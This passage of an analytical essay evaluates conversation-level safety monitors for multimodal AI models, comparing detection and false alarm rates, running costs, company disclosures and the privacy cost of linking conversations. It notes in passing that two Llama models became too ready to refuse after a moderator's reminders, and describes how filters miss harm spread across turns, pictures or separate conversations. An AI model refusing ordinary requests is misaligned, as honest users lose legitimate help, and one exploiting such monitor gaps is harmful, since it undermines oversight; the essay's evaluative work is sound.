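The last row follows from the published precision and the number of examples. LLaVAShield caught far more harm than GPT-5 mini on all three harmful collections, but it also flagged about a third of VLGuard's harmless requests. A filter can catch more harm just by flagging more requests, so a fair comparison would set both models to the same false alarm rate. Huang and colleagues consider the WildChat rates practical. That seems optimistic if every alarm blocks a conversation, because about one honest user in seven would be blocked.

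Better evidence that checking the whole conversation helps comes from a test on 129 dialogues in which both the user and the model were unsafe. A filter for pictures caught 14.7% of them, one for text caught 15.5%, and one for single exchanges caught 25.6%. At least one of the three caught 38.8%, while LLaVAShield, which reads the whole dialogue, caught 89.9%. Some of that gap must come from its training on similar dialogues. Testing LLaVAShield on the same dialogues one exchange at a time would show how much.

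Two experts also wrote 16 attacks on GPT-4o without following set patterns, and LLaVAShield detected 15. This is encouraging, but with so few attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 72% to 99%.

### Reminding the model of its rules

Zhu and colleagues, who created the SafeMT benchmark, built a moderator that warns the model instead of blocking the user. It reads the dialogue and picture, infers what the user is trying to obtain, and assigns the request to one of 17 subjects, such as fraud or financial advice. It then adds the inferred aim and the rule for that subject to the system prompt before the model answers.

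Suppose the user in the earlier example, who asked about the lock on a photographed bicycle, now asks which tools cut steel. The moderator might infer that the user wants to steal the bicycle, then remind the model not to help with crimes. The model could still explain how to choose a stronger lock.

The moderator is Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, further trained on 7,000 examples from SafeMT. In tests on open models, it reduced attack success more than LlavaGuard and clearly helped every model except LLaVA-NeXT-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-13B. Those two improved after extra training in following instructions, which suggests that a reminder helps only models that can act on it. The two Llama 3.2 models became too ready to refuse.

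The benchmark may also make the moderator look better than it is. The moderator's rules for health, finance and law require the same disclaimer as SafeMT's judge, so some of the improvement may come from added disclaimers.

A larger gap in the evidence is that every SafeMT dialogue comes from a harmful request. The moderator learned to infer harmful aims only from conversations that had them, so it might also infer one when someone loses the key to their own bicycle lock and asks how to open it. Testing on harmful dialogues cannot measure how often that would happen.

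### Missed harm, wrongly blocked users and running costs

Harmful conversations are probably a small share of the total, so even a monitor with a low false alarm rate can stop more harmless conversations than harmful ones. If one image session in 1,000 were an attempt to make a hateful story, Leng and colleagues' monitor would catch about 97 of the 100 attempts in 100,000 sessions. At its measured false alarm rate, it would also stop about 1,800 harmless sessions, roughly 95% of all the sessions it stopped.

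The false-alarm rate in real use could be much lower, because most ordinary requests look less like hateful stories than the test's harmless stories did. It could also be higher in sessions longer than the test's stories, which had two to five turns, because the monitor makes a new decision at every turn. If each decision had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a ten-turn session would have a nearly 10% chance of at least one.

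How sensitive a filter should be depends on what happens when it flags a conversation. Ending a session over a false alarm loses an honest user's work, whereas sending the model a reminder may not affect the user at all. A service could therefore use a sensitive filter to select conversations for a more careful check, and block only those that fail both.

Reading the whole conversation also takes more computation. A filter that rereads everything at each of ten requests processes 55 requests in total instead of 10, and any pictures add many more tokens. Caching can reduce this computation. Huang and colleagues warn that longer conversations may make moderation less efficient, but they give no measurements.

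### What companies disclose

Public descriptions of the filters on commercial image generators give little detail. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 refers to a "core safety stack", which OpenAI extended for Images 2.5. A brief search did not show whether these safeguards check the whole conversation, nor did it show what Google's filters check.

Leng and colleagues' experiments provide some indirect evidence. Safeguards rarely interrupted the hateful stories, but the researchers used the companies' developer interfaces, and the companies' own apps may have additional filters.

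Developers who want to add their own check may find the available tools limited. OpenAI's moderation service accepted only one picture per request when Huang and colleagues tested it. A developer could join several pictures into one, but the service caught only 7.3% of hateful stories when Leng and colleagues tried this.

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode that can produce several pictures from one prompt. A filter on the latest message could then check the request for an entire story, but a filter that checked each picture separately could still miss what the pictures show together.

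### The privacy cost of looking further back

Leng and colleagues recommend that providers keep the user's requests in order and judge them together. Within one conversation, this requires little extra data, because the provider already has to send the history to the model. But a check limited to one conversation misses harm that is spread across several.

To link conversations, a provider would have to keep them after they ended, connect them to a person, and let software compare them. One might contain a photograph of a rash, another a picture of the user's children, and a third a question about divorce. Together they would reveal far more about the user than safety filtering requires, and an intruder or a dishonest employee could misuse them. Deleting a conversation would also protect the user less if the provider kept a copy for safety checks.

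A provider could store less by keeping only a harm score for each conversation, but scores fail when the harm comes from the combination, as in the earlier bicycle theft example. Short written summaries would preserve more meaning than scores and expose less than the original photographs. But they could still contain sensitive information, and a mistake in a summary could count against a user who never sees the summary.

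Another possibility is to link a user's conversations only after one of them triggers an alarm. This would protect most people's privacy only if false alarms were rare. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 1.8% per conversation would mean that about 17% of honest users triggered at least one alarm in ten conversations. At LLaVAShield's rate of 15.1% on WildChat users, about 80% would.
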